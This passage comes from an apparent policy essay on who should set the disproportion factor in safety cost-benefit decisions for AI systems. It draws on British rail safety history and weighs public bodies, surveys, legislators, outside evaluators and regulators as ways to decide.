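When a designer chooses the disproportion factor, other people bear most of the consequences. If the designer of the prescription system chooses 3 instead of 10, it can decline to add the second reviewer. The extra deaths occur among patients, who probably never learn that anyone made the choice. Employees can ask a union or safety representative to object, but a patient, a loan applicant or a stranger whose data an AI agent leaks usually has no such representative.

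The reply is that outsiders know too little to choose well. The court in *Davies* recognised that the defendant may have the only relevant expertise. A regulator that overestimates how many errors a second reviewer would catch could force operators to spend money for almost no benefit.

The train protection story gives some support to both sides, but it also shows that even experts' figures need checking. British Rail's figures were not a crude attempt to avoid spending, since the Commission judged its report thorough and Evans later thought its cost estimate was too low. The outsider, Hidden, had underestimated the cost by more than £600 million. But the industry team that opposed the joint inquiry's timetable made serious errors in its analysis, which came to light because HSE published an outside review.

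#### Proposals that give the public more say

One proposal is for a public body to set the factor in advance. A factor of 10 would settle the prescription example, because no single change to the inputs brought C's ratio against A near 10. A factor of 3 would not, because some of those changes put the ratio above 3 and others below. Designers who knew the factor would have a strong reason to adjust the inputs. Using the same factor for a system that might delay a parcel and one that might kill a patient would also be hard to justify, so the body would need a scale of factors, and companies would argue about their place on it.

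Officials can also ask the people at risk what they would pay for safety. Evans describes research in which people placed much the same value on preventing deaths on railways as on roads, even just after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Their answers supported less spending on rail safety than the press coverage did. But surveys suit familiar risks, and few people could put a meaningful price on avoiding an accident with an AI system that does not exist yet.

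Legislators can decide this themselves, as they did with TPWS. After a crash killed 25 people in California in 2008, Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, at a cost of about 27 times the value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent. Evans quotes the American railway regulator's view that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on the system. Elected politicians have the authority to make such decisions and answer to voters for them. But they tend to act after a disaster with identifiable victims. The people whom the same money could have saved elsewhere cannot lobby, because nobody knows who they are, including the people themselves.

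A more modest approach is to let people who have suffered from a risk examine how the authorities handle it. ORR commissioned Pam Warren, who survived Ladbroke Grove, to review what had happened since the inquiries, and she was impressed by the systems and standards now in place. Such a review lets outsiders comment but not decide, and Warren's came after the inquiries' recommendations were closed. For AI, an operator could similarly consult patients before choosing the number of reviewers. Patients could say how much a late prescription matters to them, which the designer otherwise has to guess.

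#### Proposals that improve the regulator's knowledge

Independent evaluators could test the developer's figures. In the prescription example, an evaluator could run the test with planted errors, and the result would replace the designer's most doubtful input. When an analysis of an improvement to its trains gave a borderline result, the train operator LNER similarly asked specialist advisers to review the work before deciding. But a company that chooses and pays its reviewers can choose lenient ones, and it controls what they see. It can also act before they finish, as OpenAI did when it resumed training before METR and Redwood Research had verified its fixes.

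Regulators can build their own expertise. ORR is training its inspectors in cost-benefit analysis, and HSE has worked with Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators on a "sandbox", where companies and regulators examine a new use of AI together. But experts who understand frontier models are scarce, and developers can pay them more than a regulator can. A regulator that helps develop a system may also find it harder to reject.

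Extending section 40 to AI in general would make gaps in the evidence count against the developer, so the regulator could draw on the developer's knowledge without having to match it. But the rule only applies in a prosecution, which usually follows an injury, and a fine cannot undo the harm from a catastrophe. The rule would also be harsh on small operators unless designers had to give them the error rates and test results they would need for their defence.

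These proposals work better together, with each party supplying what it knows best. The designer would report costs and error rates, an evaluator would test them, and a public body would set the factor and hear from the people at risk. With a factor of 10, this process would probably lead to Option C for the prescription system. But the designer would still draw up the list of options, and could leave out a cheaper or safer one that nobody else knew was possible.
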